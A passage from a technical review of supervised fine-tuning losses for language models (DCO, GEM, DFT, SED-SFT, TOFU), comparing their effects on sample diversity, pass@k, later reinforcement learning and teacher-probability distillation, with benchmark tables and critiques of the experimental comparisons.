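The contrast was greater when they trained the model to give answers without reasoning. Over four epochs of cross-entropy training, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4% while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. A model that is right 4% of the time but solves most problems within 256 attempts is probably making many lucky guesses, so pass@256 may have fallen partly because the model made fewer of these guesses, rather than because it lost solution methods. DCO worked best when $N$ in training was close to the number of attempts in testing, so a developer has to know in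 advance how many samples users will draw.

They also applied the idea to formal proofs, where software checks each step. Here the loss limits the model's confidence in each step, and a stricter limit leads to a wider search. Five models with different limits, given about 4,000 attempts each, together proved 43.6% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark. One cross-entropy model given the same total number of attempts proved 39.5%. Individually, the five models proved 37.0 to 39.5%, so most of the gain came from combining them. Five cross-entropy models trained with different random seeds would have been a fairer comparison.

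### Does a more varied model gain more from reinforcement learning?

RL can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it, so a model whose responses are more varied before RL might learn more from it. Chen, Liu and Meng tested this by fine-tuning two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 mathematics examples with different losses, then running the same RL on 2,069 problems. One of the other losses was DFT, which weights each token's loss by the model's confidence in that token and so favours what the model already predicts. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

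| Loss used in SFT | Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | Llama 3.2 3B, after RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.25% | 35.65% | 43.33% | 56.00% |
| GEM | 20.58% | 32.66% | 40.89% | 55.46% |
| DFT | 25.43% | 30.95% | 54.24% | 55.36% |
| SED-SFT without the switch | 21.48% | 35.10% | 42.24% | 56.60% |
| SED-SFT | 22.04% | 37.71% | 42.29% | 57.20% |

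Accuracy after SFT seems to be a poor guide to accuracy after RL. SED-SFT was slightly behind cross-entropy before RL, but after RL it was ahead by 2.06 points on Llama and 1.20 on Qwen. On both models, DFT ranked first after SFT and last after RL.

More diverse samples didn't reliably come with better scores either. On competition problems, GEM's samples overlapped less than those of the cross-entropy model (Self-BLEU 38.5 against 43.1), but GEM scored three points lower on Llama. Chen, Liu and Meng think GEM encourages variety at positions where only one token is right. Consistent with this, SED-SFT without the switch fell slightly behind cross-entropy on Llama.

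The 2.06-point gain also depends heavily on the settings. The researchers tried six combinations of threshold and number of top tokens on Llama, and accuracy after RL ranged from 34.18% to 37.71%. The average was 35.81%, almost the same as with cross-entropy, and the main result uses the best of the six. AMC 2023 and a set of Chinese university entrance questions contributed 62% of the gain. The results have no error bars, so they only suggest that the right kind of diversity helps RL, and a developer shouldn't expect a two-point gain on a new model without further tuning.

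Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test TOFU with later RL, and Li and colleagues mention it only as a possible use of GEM.

### Learning from a teacher's full probabilities

If another model wrote the training responses, a developer may be able to record its probabilities for every possible next token as well as the token it chose. Training on those probabilities is a form of distillation. It differs from the distillation used in translation, where the smaller model learns from the teacher's finished text. If the teacher gives token $a$ a probability of $p_a$, the loss and its gradient are

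$$\ell = -\sum_a p_a \log q_a, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a} = q_a - p_a$$

With $K$ sampled responses, the share that start with $a$ replaces $p_a$ at the first token. That share approaches $p_a$ as $K$ grows, so full probabilities give the same information at that position as unlimited responses would. With 16 samples, the estimate of a 30% probability would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

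This works only for the prefixes in the training text. Suppose a teacher starts a quicksort 30% of the time, but the recorded response is a merge sort. The student learns how often to start a quicksort, but this prompt gives it no examples of how to continue one, because every later position belongs to the merge sort. For that, it has to rely on other prompts and its earlier training. Recording the teacher's probabilities along a second, different response would fill this gap, but that would be multi-response training.

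Storing full probabilities for a 400-token program also takes about 51 million numbers with a 128,000-token vocabulary, unless the developer keeps only the most likely tokens. It is unclear whether this kind of distillation works with TOFU, because Klypa and Cherednichenko's analysis of TOFU's gradient assumes a single observed token.

### Evidence about alternatives or an assumption

In the sorting example, GEM would treat the 30% token the same way if it started a broken program. The loss depends only on the model's own probabilities and the one observed token, and neither shows whether an alternative is valid. Extra responses provide that information, and can be evidence for or against an alternative. If quicksorts make up 30% of the target, 16 random responses will almost always include one, so if none did, that would be good evidence that quicksorts are rarer than 30%.

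The assumption behind these losses is still reasonable in many cases. A pretrained model's probabilities reflect a huge amount of text, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples may provide little information about which alternatives are acceptable. Trusting the pretrained model makes less sense when fine-tuning is meant to change its usual behaviour. For example, a company that bans an unsafe function wants its model to stop using that function, even if the pretrained model used it often.

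The amount of data matters too. Ordinary SFT moved towards the target's diversity as Skobelev and colleagues added data, whether the model started out too narrow or too varied. The modified losses have a different optimum, which is over-dispersed. With unlimited data from the 70/30 target, GEM would settle at 64/36, a collision ratio of 0.93, and TOFU with the settings in the table at 57/43, a ratio of 0.88. With little data, this bias could offset the narrowing caused by noise and memorisation, but with plenty it is an error. A sampling temperature of 0.7 would correct it exactly for GEM, but TOFU has no equally simple correction.

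None of the four papers that propose these losses compares them with multi-response data, and Amin and colleagues varied only the data. Klypa and Cherednichenko could easily have made the comparison in their UltraFeedback runs, since that dataset has four responses per prompt, but they kept only the highest-scoring one. CodeContests would be a better dataset for the test because its responses to the same problem vary more. Researchers could train one model with GEM on a single random program per problem and another with cross-entropy on four, using the same number of updates and tuning the sampling temperature separately for each. They could then check which algorithms appear among the correct programs to see whether GEM had preserved valid methods or only spread probability more widely.
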